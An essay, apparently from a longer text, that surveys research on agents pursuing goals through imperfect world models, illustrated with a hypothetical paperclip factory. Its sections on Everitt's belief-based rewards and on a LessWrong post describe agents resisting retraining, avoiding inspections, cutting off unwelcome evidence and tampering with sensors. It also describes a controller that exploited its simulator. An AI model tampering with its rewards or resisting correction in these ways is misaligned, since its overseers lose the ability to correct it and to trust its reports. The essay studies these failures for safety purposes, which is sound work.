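If training rewarded only correct predictions, the agent would have a reason to use a delusion box. Hibbard's book suggests training the agent with the utility function of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which favours genuine observations.

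Timing the learning periods by prediction accuracy works poorly when they are most needed. An agent that has stopped observing something because it is certain of it will make no visible errors about it, so nothing will trigger a learning period. A fixed schedule avoids this problem, but the agent has to be willing to follow it.

Hibbard proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can rewrite itself will not change its utility function, because it judges every change by its current function. This is reassuring if the current function is the right one, but it also gives the agent a motive to cancel a planned switch to a learning period, since that switch would change its utility function. Hibbard's book describes a closely related conflict, in which an agent should update its utility function as its model improves but might calculate that removing the updates would better serve its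 current function. One remedy he proposes is to use two agents, one that only learns a model and takes no actions in the world, and another that acts on the result.

### Rewards based on beliefs

Everitt and colleagues examine this conflict in their paper on reward tampering and develop Hibbard's idea into belief-based rewards. At each step, a program computes a reward from the agent's belief state. Observations no longer determine the reward directly and serve only to keep the beliefs accurate.

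This is difficult because belief states need interpreting. Suppose the agent stores its belief about the machine as two numbers, the probability that it is running and the probability that it is jammed, and the program gives a reward equal to the first number. The belief (0.9, 0.1) then earns 0.9. If retraining changes the agent's predictive model so that it stores the numbers in the opposite order, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9) and earns 0.1. The agent would now get more reward for jams, although nothing in the factory has changed.

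How an agent responds to this possibility depends on whether it considers, when planning, that a changed model would lead it to choose differently later. Everitt and colleagues conclude (Claim 8) that an agent that does so may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. It could still read the counter and update its beliefs, since that only applies the existing model to new evidence. But it might resist a check that could lead the owner to retrain the model. It would have less reason to resist if the owner adjusted the reward program to match the new model.

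Other agents choose each action as if they would use their present model to choose all the later ones. According to Claim 9, an agent of this kind has no instrumental goal to influence its predictive model, so it has no motive to corrupt the model or to stop the owner from correcting it. It also has no motive to seek correction, because it plans as though the correction would never affect its choices. The owner would have to schedule any retraining.

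Both claims assume that the reward program stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that neither the model nor its beliefs directly affect the rest of the world. The model would not be private if, for example, a screen showed the agent's stock estimate to the owner, who then ordered wire according to it. The agent could get more wire by altering the estimate, so it would have a reason to interfere with the model.

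Under these assumptions, the agent gains nothing by adopting a favourable belief without evidence, such as that fewer of its pieces are faulty. Everitt and colleagues point out that their agents choose according to their current beliefs about the future, and under those beliefs, adopting the favourable one would not lead to more paperclips.

An agent that does not tamper with its model may still fail at the task if the reward program misinterprets its beliefs. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that belief-based rewards solve the problem of forged inputs only if the program can accurately infer from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise the agent may seek out belief states that the program misinterprets. The program should be able in principle to interpret the beliefs correctly, because the agent has no reason to disturb the relationship between the world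 and its beliefs.

The observations must also reveal progress at least sometimes. In the grid with the fake diamonds, the agent starts with a clear view and can clear it again later, so a model that learns to predict observations has to keep track of the real diamonds. If the fakes covered the lens permanently, the real diamonds would not affect what the agent saw, and its model could predict observations without representing them.

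### Paying for certainty

The way the program converts beliefs into reward also affects whether the agent wants to look. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a crate contains good paperclips. An inspection would settle the question at no cost, and the answer would make no difference to anything else the agent does. Its expected reward under three possible rules is:

| Reward for the crate | Without inspection | With inspection |
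|---|---|---|
| The agent's probability that the paperclips are good | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 if that probability is above 0.95, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 if that probability is above 0.8, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

If the reward equals the probability, the agent is indifferent to inspecting the crate. With a threshold of 0.95, it will inspect the crate because it gets no reward otherwise. With a threshold of 0.8, it already has the full reward and could lose it by looking, so it will keep the crate shut. Everitt and colleagues suggest issuing reward only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which encourages the agent to produce evidence of what it has done. The crate example shows that the standard of clarity has to be high enough, because too low a standard gives the agent a reason to avoid checks.

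Another option is to reward the agent directly for reducing its uncertainty. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) contrasts this approach with standard POMDPs, in which information has value only through its eventual effect on reward. Designers usually set the weight on uncertainty by hand, but the paper derives one for certain classes of problem, including some in which testing something doesn't change it. This reward doesn't help when the agent is certain but wrong, because the agent then expects to learn nothing from looking.

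### When a check is worth making

Most agents get no reward for certainty, so they check only if the result might improve what they do. The value of information measures this improvement. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that a variable has value of information if the agent can reach a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding than it can without observing it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) calls the resulting motive an observation incentive.

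*Agent Incentives* also offers a test of whether a variable is useful to an agent, using only a diagram of which variables influence which. In one example, a program predicts the grades of new students. The students' schools affect their grades and their gender doesn't, so the program has a use for the school but not for the gender. The test can show that a variable is useless, but it can't guarantee that a variable is useful.

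The number of paperclips already in the store passes the test but may still be useless to the agent. The diagram allows it to have value because it contributes to the total the agent wants to maximise. However, the agent's best plan is probably to keep the machine running whether the store holds 400,000 paperclips or 200,000, since the existing stock adds the same amount to the score of every plan. An agent that really wants as many paperclips as possible may therefore have no interest in the Friday weighing. It would become interested if a shortfall could reveal something it can fix, such as a leaking roof or a run of faulty pieces. The owner needs the number either way, in order to supply customers.

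*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) includes a theorem that extra information can't reduce what an ideal decision maker can achieve, so the practical question is whether the information is worth the resources needed to obtain it. The theorem applies to agents that score outcomes, so it doesn't cover the agent that is rewarded for holding a belief and keeps its crate shut to avoid evidence that could change that belief.

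An agent will therefore check the world unprompted if its goal scores the modelled state of the world and not its sensors, its model leaves it unsure about something, finding out could change what it does, and it expects to gain more from checking than it loses. These conditions also determine how often it checks. Suppose the counter is broken, so only an inspection can reveal a jam. At the start of each hour the machine jams with probability 0.01, and it stays jammed until an inspection. As before, each inspection means 50 fewer paperclips, and a jam means 980 fewer an hour. On average, the agent loses about 40 paperclips an hour to inspections and jams if it inspects every two hours, about 36 if it inspects every three, and about 37 if it inspects every four, so it will inspect every three hours without any instruction from the owner.

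If the agent's model wrongly gives the chance of a jam as 0.0001, the agent will inspect about every 32 hours, and its average loss will rise to about 148 paperclips an hour. It will also find a jam at more than a quarter of its inspections, when it expected one in about 300. If it is still learning, it will soon correct the model and inspect more often. But if its model rules out jams altogether, it will never inspect the machine and so never make the observation that would correct the model.

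## Whether a goal can be about the world and not only about the model

The agent that inspects its machine every three hours only ever scores its model's predictions about the paperclips, not the paperclips themselves. Some critics of the paperclip maximiser conclude that the real number of paperclips, the last column of the table, can't be a goal at all. They argue that an agent told to pursue it would pursue its own estimate, and that once the agent could edit its model, it would do so instead of making paperclips.

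### The argument that every goal is about the model

The critics' argument has five steps:

1. An agent chooses between plans by comparing their outcomes.
2. It can compare outcomes only as its model represents them.
3. Its goal is therefore about representations.
4. Editing a representation takes less effort than making paperclips.
5. An agent that can edit its model will therefore do so.

Defenders of real-world goals accept the first two steps and reject the third. The agent needs a model to make predictions, but the predictions can be about something other than the model. Suppose the agent considers writing an extra million paperclips into its model. If the model represents both the store of paperclips and the agent's own records, the agent predicts that the edit will change the records but not the store. A scoring rule based on the predicted state of the store therefore gives the plan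 no credit.

The agent can reach this conclusion from within its model by judging the edit with the model it has before the edit. The table compares this way of scoring with one that uses the estimate the agent expects to have later. The last row assumes that a second warehouse reports about 200 broken paperclips a day by telephone, and that the updating program treats a day without a call as a day without breakages.

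| Plan | Extra paperclips, as the present model predicts | Average rise in the agent's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Run the machine for an hour | 980 | 980 |
| Write a million paperclips into the model | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Cut the telephone line for a day | 0 | 200 |

The two scores agree whenever the agent will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule from its present model, because its possible later estimates then average to its present prediction, as they did with the counter reading. The scores differ only when a plan interferes with how the agent will form its later beliefs.

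The critics describe an agent that uses the last column, while the defenders describe one that uses the middle column. A programmer could write either rule, so the third step does not hold for all agents. It is still a fair warning about any agent whose designer has not decided which score it uses.

### Who updates the model

The disagreement is about what updates the model. If a fixed program updates it and the agent can't alter that program, the agent can't just write a million paperclips into the model. It can still influence the evidence, as with the telephone line, so the choice of score still matters. A fixed program may also be unable to use evidence that its designer didn't foresee.

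Another option is for a separate part of the agent to pursue only accuracy. *Embedded Agency* considers a deliberately simple design in which one subsystem aims for accurate beliefs and another uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. The second subsystem may deceive the first if it becomes much more capable. The two would also compete for resources. A subsystem that gains from any correct prediction might study the leaves outside the window instead of next month's wire deliveries, because the leaves are easier to predict.

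The defenders would let a single agent make all these decisions. It would improve its model wherever it expected greater accuracy to yield more paperclips, and it would reject edits that made its results look better than they were, because it could tell from its present model that those edits were false. This fits Hibbard's proof that his agent leaves its switch alone. However, an agent that relies on its present model is poorly placed to judge revisions to that model, as with the agent whose model ruled out jams.

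So an agent with a goal about the world need not falsify its own records. The defenders still have to explain what makes the "paperclips" in its model stand for real ones. *The Pointers Problem*, a LessWrong post about human values, shows why this is difficult. Someone may hope that a person who disappeared ten years ago is living happily, even if they will never find out. Merely believing it wouldn't give them what they want. But the happiness they hope for is a latent variable in their model, one they infer rather than observe directly, and nothing guarantees that it corresponds to anything outside the model.

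### How training can produce the wrong goal

An environmental goal is a goal about some result outside the agent. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article from an online reference site, gives the example of putting an apricot on a plate. The agent watches the room through a camera, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot there. At first the reward and the apricot always go together. But a more capable agent could fool the person with easily made fakes, take control of the button, or alter the signal between the button and itself.

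The article turns this into a toy problem. Let E be whether there is an apricot on the plate, S the camera picture, and R the reward. During training, the designer limits the agent to a narrow range of actions for which R always equals E. The range then widens to include actions that produce R without E and are easier than making an apricot. An agent trained by standard methods would probably make apricots in the first phase and switch to the easier actions in the second.

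In the factory, the agent might train for 1,000 hours with a robot arm too short to reach the counter. Its learned goal could then be described equally well as getting high readings or making many pieces. Another 1,000 hours with the same arm wouldn't distinguish the two, because both goals would recommend the same actions. If the owner fitted a longer arm, the agent could raise the readings by tampering with the counter, and the two goals would then recommend different actions.

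In the toy problem, the agent must eventually be able to forge S as well. If the camera always showed the plate truthfully, an agent that had learned to pursue a certain picture would appear to have learned to pursue apricots. The test must also require the agent to get better at producing apricots as its range of actions grows, because otherwise the designer could pass it by switching off learning.

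One possible solution is to train the agent not to tamper. Each time the agent becomes able to do more, an extra signal marks which of its new ways of getting reward are fake. After several rounds, the designer switches the signal off and hopes that the agent has learned the general lesson. In a signed remark on the page, Yudkowsky considers this the easier approach to try, but worries that it would teach the agent only to avoid interfering with the reward itself. If somebody else began to interfere with the reward button, he would trust an agent more if it had learned what the reward was meant to indicate.

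Causal identification aims to give an agent a goal about the world by directing that goal at a latent cause of what the agent senses. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes an agent that is shown pictures of strawberries. It might learn that a strawberry is a certain arrangement of pixels, or that a strawberry is among the causes of those pixels. Only the first lesson would lead it to hold a photograph of a strawberry in front of its own camera.

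He proposes a test for an algorithm that is said to teach the second lesson. The agent must have a causal model of its surroundings and be able to form concepts at any level of that model, including its sense data. It must also be able to learn and pursue a goal, and to deceive its own senses or make fakes. The algorithm passes if the agent pursues only the real thing when it could have used a fake.

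### Several causes behind the same label

The difficulty is that a picture or a label has many causes. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* describes one person placing objects on a pedestal while another presses a button for each strawberry. A strawberry comes from a farm, the first person puts it on the pedestal, and the second sees it, judges it to be a strawberry and presses the button. The designer wants the agent to pick out the strawberry from this chain, but the labels fit "things from strawberry farms", "things that this person takes for strawberries" and "whatever gets the button pressed" about as well as they fit "strawberries".

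Causes nearer the button fit the labels better because they also account for mistakes. If the second person slips and presses the button for a scarf, a theory of what moves the button can explain the label, but a theory of strawberries can't.

Hibbard's rule for choosing models, which weighs fit against length, shows how large this advantage can be. Suppose an inspector labels 1,000 pieces as good or faulty paperclips and gets 10 wrong. The hypothesis that the labels mark good paperclips, with a 1% error rate, gives these labels a probability of 0.99^990 × 0.01^10, or about 2^(−81). A hypothesis about the inspector that predicts every label, including the mistakes, gives them a probability of 1. Under the rule, the second hypothesis wins unless it is more than 81 bits longer. A full theory of an inspector would be far longer than that, but the advantage grows to about 808 bits with 10,000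 labels at the same error rate. An agent that already models the inspector for other reasons also needs few extra bits to refer to that model.

Experiments can strengthen the wrong hypothesis. An agent could test whether the label follows the strawberry or the button by pressing the button when the pedestal is empty. The label would come back positive, which supports the hypothesis that it follows the button. A third person with an override button would add another link to the chain, and the agent could manipulate or bypass that person too.

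In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski examines a design that separates learning about the world from learning the goal. One part of the system learns a model of the world and is trained only to predict accurately. Another part learns from labelled examples which states in that model count as success, such as a finished bridge. If the system then thinks of a new way to fool its camera, it should reject the plan because it wouldn't build a bridge.

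This design cannot rule out the hypothesis that success means exactly the situations people labelled as successes when they trained the system. That hypothesis fits the training labels at least as well as the intended concept does, because it describes those labels. Adding counterexamples doesn't help, because the hypothesis describes their labels too.

Demski suggests letting people judge the hypotheses directly, perhaps by classifying invented cases. The factory owner could consider an imaginary world in which 5,000 paperclips lie in a store that no inspector has ever seen. The intended concept counts these paperclips and the hypothesis about labels doesn't, so the owner's answer would separate the two. But the answer would also fit the hypothesis "whatever the owner would approve of when given a description", so it would not rule that out. The system would also have to explain its model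 in terms people can understand, which is itself a difficult problem.

The pointing-finger article considers several other remedies. A conservative agent would stay close to its training examples, for instance by buying the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket. The agent could ask which concept its trainers meant. A designer could also forbid the goal from referring to the person with the button, but the agent might then learn properties of the object so complicated that they amount to a hidden model of that person. Limiting the concept's complexity might prevent this. The article doesn't regard the problem as hopeless.

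Another approach starts with an unexplained regularity instead of a set of labels. In Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, imaginary scientists observe a grid of cells through two sensors, A and B. They notice that one pattern across the two readings occurs surprisingly often and suppose that an object they call a glider causes it, though they don't know that a glider is an arrangement of five live cells. They train a model to reproduce the sensor readings and expect gliders to correspond to some structure inside it. The factory owner could similarly look for whatever makes the counter and the scale agree. That would be paperclips only if the agent wasn't forging both readings in the data.

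### Two worlds that look the same

Even a goal aimed at the right cause depends on what the agent can find out. Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief state can't contain more information than the history of actions and observations it summarises. Suppose one crate is full of paperclips, and another has paperclips on top, sand in the middle and the right total weight. If the agent has only weighed each crate and looked at the top layer, it holds the same belief about both and must treat them alike, although one contains thousands more paperclips.

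An agent that scores plans by its own predictions can still have a goal about the world rather than about its beliefs. Suppose an agent ships 5,000 paperclips to a place from which no news will return. If it packs them in plain boxes, 4,000 will escape rust. If it wraps them in oiled paper, 4,900 will, but the paper uses resources that could have made 100 more paperclips at home. An agent that scores the total number of paperclips it predicts will choose the oiled paper, because 4,900 is more than 4,100. An agent that scores only what it will later observe will choose the plain boxes, because it will see the extra 100 at home. The two agents have the same information but choose differently, so their goals must differ.

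A check can distinguish two possible worlds only if some observation would differ between them. Emptying the crate or pushing a rod through it would reveal the sand. For the shipment, the agent could keep a sample box under similar conditions and open it after a year. That would test its theory of rust, and so its decision about the paper, but it wouldn't show what happened to the paperclips it shipped.

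### When "paperclip" matches nothing in the model

An agent that keeps learning may also replace the concepts that define its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of things and states in a model. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that knows classical physics must keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so the old goal would have nothing to apply to.

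A goal defined over sensor readings avoids this crisis, because the set of possible readings stays the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. De Blanc rejects this solution because the reward signal is only a proxy for the changes people want. Defining the goal over the world instead protects it from fake readings but exposes it to changes in the agent's model.

His own solution translates the goal. He looks for a map that takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The value of a new state is then

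new value(s) = Σ P(t | s) × old value(t)

where s is a state of the new model and t a state of the old one. A second map runs in the other direction. A search program adjusts both until each model, with the help of the maps, predicts the results of actions and the observations as nearly as possible as the other does.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The search found several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this translation:

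| Place in the new model | Place in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The formula would preserve some other goals less precisely. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old second place, the formula would give the new second place a value of 1 and the new middle place about 0.5, though nobody had decided that the middle should count for half. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

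Without a way to translate its goal into a new model of the world, an agent might keep pursuing that goal in an imagined world. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* considers an agent that must make diamonds, which its programmers define as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. In the agent's models, atoms are the most basic objects. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, the agent can explain the results only by supposing that a giant computer made of basic atoms is simulating them. It then tries to make diamonds in the world it imagines outside that computer.

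A factory agent could make a similar mistake while believing the right theory. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.999 to models in which nothing matches its old definition of a paperclip, and 0.001 to a bizarre model in which something does. Every plan scores zero under the likely models, so the agent chooses between plans using only the bizarre one.

A commenter on the diamond article objects that the problem arises only because the goal is written directly into a particular model. Whatever process first taught the agent a concept could teach it again in the new model. In Demski's design, the system can use the original examples to relearn which states count as success. This is a good answer for concepts learned from examples, but it brings back the question of which cause the examples identify.

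The problem can also arise before the agent discovers new physics. According to the diamond article, an agent is likely to find more efficient ways of representing things much earlier. The factory agent might start tracking kilograms of stock instead of individual pieces, and its model would then have nothing that represents a single paperclip.

The owner can check a translation by showing the agent the paperclips and faulty pieces it trained on and seeing whether the new model sorts them as the old one did. If it doesn't, the translation is wrong. Even if it does, the old concept may not cover some cases, such as a strip of a hundred paperclips that nobody has cut apart. Inspecting the strip more closely won't show whether it counts as a hundred, one or none, so the owner has to decide.

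Some concepts have no successor in the agent's new model. *The Pointers Problem* asks what an AI should do for a person who wants ghosts to be happy if there are no ghosts. A check could establish at most that nothing in the world fits the concept. The agent would then do better to ask its owner than to act on whatever improbable model still contains the old concept. But to follow an instruction to ask its owner, the agent must also be able to find the concept of an owner in its new model.

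## Plans that succeed only in the model

An agent can aim to make real paperclips, leave its counter and records alone, and still choose a bad plan, because it compares plans by its model's predictions. An imperfect model overrates some plans and underrates others, so the plan with the highest prediction is more likely than most to be overrated, even if the agent never deceives itself.

### The optimiser's curse

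Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), which is about analysts who estimate the value of each option and recommend the one with the highest estimate. The effect occurs even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let v be the true value of a plan and e the agent's estimate of it. The agent chooses plan c, which has the highest estimate, while plan b is really the best. Then

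e(c) − v(c) ≥ e(b) − v(b)

because e(c) is at least as high as e(b), and v(c) is no higher than v(b). Plan b is the same plan whatever errors the agent makes, so e(b) − v(b) averages zero. The left-hand side is the agent's disappointment, and its average therefore can't be negative. It is above zero if errors ever make some other plan look better than b.

The size of the disappointment depends on how many plans the agent compares. Suppose every plan is truly worth 0, and the errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For ten plans, Smith and Winkler put the average disappointment at 1.54. Chen and Tyler (1999) give an approximation for any number of plans n:

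Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/n))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the point on the bell curve with that share of the area to its left. The last column of the table applies the result to a factory where every plan actually makes 980 good paperclips an hour and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 50.

| Plans compared | Apparent value of the best-looking plan, if all are worth 0 | Apparent hourly output, if all make 980 |
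|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 980 |
| 10 | 1.5 | about 1,057 |
| 100 | 2.5 | about 1,105 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | about 1,142 |

More search widens the gap, though more and more slowly. A million plans would bring it to a little under 5 standard deviations.

Errors that affect all the plans alike don't have this effect. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options, each with an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low. If the errors are independent, the analyst picks an overestimated option 75% of the time, because that is how often at least one estimate is too high. If both estimates always err together, they are too high only half the time, and the errors cancel on average. A mistaken forecast of the wire supply might therefore do less harm than a mistake about one particular way of running the machine.

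The gap also shrinks when one plan is clearly better than the rest, but by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three plans with true values one standard deviation apart, they originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 because their simulation contained an error.

### When the error reduces production

If all the plans are equally good, the agent's only loss from overrating the one it picks is that it may order too many crates. It is more likely to lose when it compares untested plans with a method it knows well. Suppose the current method reliably makes 980 paperclips an hour. The agent thinks of 100 new methods, each of which would really make 900, and its estimates of their output have errors with a standard deviation of 50. The highest estimate will be about 1,025. The chance that at least one new method looks better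 than the current one is above 99%, so the agent will almost certainly switch and make 80 fewer paperclips an hour.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent expected before making it. Suppose the true output of new methods is normally distributed around 900, with a standard deviation of 25. Bayes' rule then gives

corrected estimate = 900 + 25² / (25² + 50²) × (estimate − 900)

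The fraction is one fifth, so an estimate of 1,025 becomes 925 and the agent keeps its current method. If the probabilities in the formula are right, the option with the highest corrected estimate will, on average, do as well as that estimate.

Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities would come from. The factory agent could get them from a record of how new methods turned out in the past, provided it had measured their real output. The correction is therefore only as good as that record, and it may fail for a method unlike any the agent has tried.

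### Searching inside the mind

Most planning agents search for plans rather than compare plans they are given. A LessWrong post, *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world*, argues that a powerful search makes the problem worse. The post imagines an AI that plans as AlphaGo does. AlphaGo is a Go-playing program that explores possible continuations before it chooses a move. If the AI's model of the world were perfect, a strong enough search would optimise the world itself. With an imperfect model, a deep search may find a plan that works only in the model.

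The post draws a comparison with chess, where two strong programs playing each other sometimes both estimate that they have a small advantage. Each steers towards positions it rates highly, so the game tends to reach positions where their ratings disagree most. Even without an opponent, an agent working on a hard problem could similarly steer towards situations where its model is too optimistic.

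According to the post, an agent could reduce this danger by including its own search in its model and allowing for the errors that the search will select. The post also makes the stronger claim that an agent may know its model is wrong and still optimise within it. In its example, the designers want to keep the error. The agent's model predicts that any forbidden act, such as deceiving people, leads to a very bad final state. No forbidden act led to that state in training, and the model contains enough information to show this, but training leaves the prediction uncorrected. The agent considers removing the error, but it judges this plan with its current model. That model predicts that the rewritten agent would commit forbidden acts and end up in the bad state, so the agent keeps the error.

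The example requires an agent that makes two inconsistent predictions and uses only one to choose. If the agent updated all its predictions by Bayes' rule, every forbidden act that passed without disaster would lower its estimate of the disaster's probability, unless it had been certain of the disaster from the start. So the stronger claim doesn't apply to every planner with an imperfect model. It is most plausible where designers have prevented evidence from changing part of the model, or where an agent resists retraining, which Everitt and colleagues showed some agents with belief-based rewards might do.

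A commenter on the post objects that people and companies have very limited models and still optimise, mostly by trial and error. Companies, for example, gradually reduce the tax they pay by making predictions, trying things and learning from the results, without a perfect model of tax law. Another commenter says that an agent has to stop and think again only when it is completely surprised, not when it meets uncertainty it has allowed for. For example, an agent that gives an 80% probability to state X and 20% to state Y can plan five steps assuming X, knowing that step three will reveal whether X is wrong, and prepare different fourth and fifth steps for that case. If switching would be too difficult by then, it can begin with an experiment.

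Trial and error works well in the example of the 100 new methods. On average, between five and six of them look better than the current one. If the agent tries each of these for an hour, measures the output accurately and drops those that disappoint, it loses about 440 paperclips before returning to the current method. The same policy would be disastrous if one of the new methods burned down the factory. Trial and error also needs failures the agent can observe, so it wouldn't help if a new method produced paperclips that broke a year after leaving the store.

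### Accuracy as a second aim

An agent that depends on correction from the world needs some part that does the correcting. *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, another LessWrong post, argues that this limits the goals an agent can have. It divides an agent that optimises the world into a causal model that corrects itself, a value function that ranks states of the world, and a search that uses both to choose actions. The process that updates the model is then also an optimiser, but it aims at accuracy, while the search aims at highly ranked states.

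A search much more capable than the model could corrupt it, as with the two subsystems in *Embedded Agency*. The post adds that a model much more capable than the search could feed it misleading predictions, so that the search changed the world to match them. It concludes that the value function must include an instruction not to break the model, and that this requirement contradicts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis about goals and intelligence.

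In the comments, one reader replies that an accurate model can be only an instrumental goal, as inspections are for the factory agent. Another objects to treating the model and the values as separate agents in conflict. These replies answer the argument about orthogonality, because needing accurate beliefs as a means doesn't restrict what the agent seeks for its own sake.

They don't show that the instrumental motive to learn will be strong enough. The first commenter to reply adds that the agent must already have a model that can support the conclusion that learning would help. The optimiser's curse adds to this difficulty. If the model wrongly predicts that a new method never jams, the error makes the method look attractive and inspecting the machine look pointless.

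### A controller that cheated its simulator

The problem appears in experiments with learned simulators, usually called world models. Researchers train a network to predict what an environment will do, then use its predictions to train a policy, a rule for choosing actions. *RENEW* (2026) defines model exploitation as a policy finding transitions that the model misestimates and using them to get high returns that don't carry over to the real environment.

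*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) describes an early and well-known case. Ha and Schmidhuber used a video game in which the player has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained a network on them to predict the next image, in compressed form, and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely in the network's simulation of the game.

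In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. It could also move in a way that made fireballs vanish as they began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller had access to the simulator's internal memory, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator more random, which they did by raising a setting called the temperature. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it on 100 real games:

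| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play averages 210 in the real game, so the controllers with near-perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so almost any policy would have scored well and the high score doesn't really reflect clever search. The vanishing fireballs are better evidence that a controller exploited the simulation.

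Randomness helped because a trick that depends on precise errors in the simulator becomes unreliable when the simulator varies. But anyone choosing the temperature by simulated scores alone would have picked 0.10, and it took tests in the real game to find that 1.15 was better.

### Short rollouts from real states

A rollout is a sequence of predicted steps, each of which starts from the last prediction, so errors accumulate. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, worked out how far a policy's real return could fall below its return in the model. If the policy is the one that collected the training data, their bound on the gap is

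2γ × r × ε / (1 − γ)²

where r is the largest possible reward, ε is the model's error at each step on a scale from 0 to 1, and γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before. With r = 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the gap could be as large as 198. The highest possible return is only 100, so even a model with an error of 1% per step comes with no guarantee at all. The bound becomes looser still when the policy changes, because the new policy visits states that the training data didn't cover.

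Janner and colleagues start each model rollout from a state the agent has visited in the real environment and stop it after k steps. Their first bound for this method is best at k = 0, which means not using the model. They then measured the model's error as the policy changed and found that it grew more slowly than they had assumed in the bound, especially when the model had more training data. A bound that uses the measured error can justify short rollouts.

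The method, called model-based policy optimisation, was tested on simulated robots. On a hopping robot, the best schedule lengthened the rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps gave worse results, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. On a four-legged robot, the method needed 300,000 real steps to match what a leading model-free method achieved in 3 million.

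For the hopping robot, the policy's returns in the model closely followed its real returns, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate real returns. Janner and colleagues conclude that a policy may not exploit its model at all if the rollouts are short enough. But they also used several networks and picked one at random for each prediction, so their results don't separate the effect of short rollouts from the effect of using several networks.

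Researchers still use the approach. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) teaches it and describes real transitions as essential anchors against the model's bias, even when predicted transitions outnumber them 5 to 20 times. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, probably because the agent plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. Replanning lets each new observation correct the model's last prediction before the error grows.

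### Whether a better model would be enough

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal reason to doubt that a model can be made accurate enough to prevent exploitation. It calls a model exploitable if one policy does better than another in the model but worse in the real environment. If the agent may use any policy, including ones that change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all pairs of policies as the environment does, or either the model or the environment values all policies equally. The paper extends the result to other large sets of policies. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies can help, but comes with no general guarantee.

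This result is weaker than it may sound, because the definition requires only one reversed pair of policies, regardless of the size of the loss. Both policies might be so terrible that no agent would consider them. For a relaxed definition with a small tolerance, the paper derives a planning horizon within which the agent is safe, which fits the success of short rollouts.

The paper also proves that for every reversed pair of policies, some faulty reward function would reverse the same pair even if the agent's model were perfect. An owner who sees only that the agent chose the worse policy therefore can't tell whether its model or its goal is at fault.

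### Long rollouts and fresh data

Short rollouts are poorly suited to plans whose results appear only after thousands of steps. Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, tested long rollouts in a video game where two teams of five heroes fight over towers. The policy trained only in a learned simulator, in imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, then played real games against the built-in opponent.

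At first the policy won no games. Longer episodes and changes to the reward raised its win rate on one of the two sides to 33.7%, but further training lowered it. In two runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. Kieto compared real wins during one collapse with five measurements from training, including the simulated reward and the number of simulated deaths, and found no correlation stronger than 0.37. Real kills and deaths, by contrast, fell along with real wins, because the policy was learning to stop fighting. An agent that relied on its own simulated results would have had no sign of the collapse.

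The simulator was accurate on the games it had trained on but not on the games this policy produced, where it predicted 1.79 times the real number of fallen towers. After 200 steps, its predictions of the remaining health of heroes and towers were worse than assuming that nothing would change. Kieto then retrained the simulator continuously on the policy's latest real games, which brought its count of fallen towers to within 16% of the real number. With the training method otherwise unchanged, the retrained simulator raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.5 to 14.7).

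Kieto also penalised the policy for moving away from the version that had done best in real games and replaced that version only when a new one won clearly more often. With this penalty, fresh data and a changed reward, the policy won 421 of 600 real games (70.2%).

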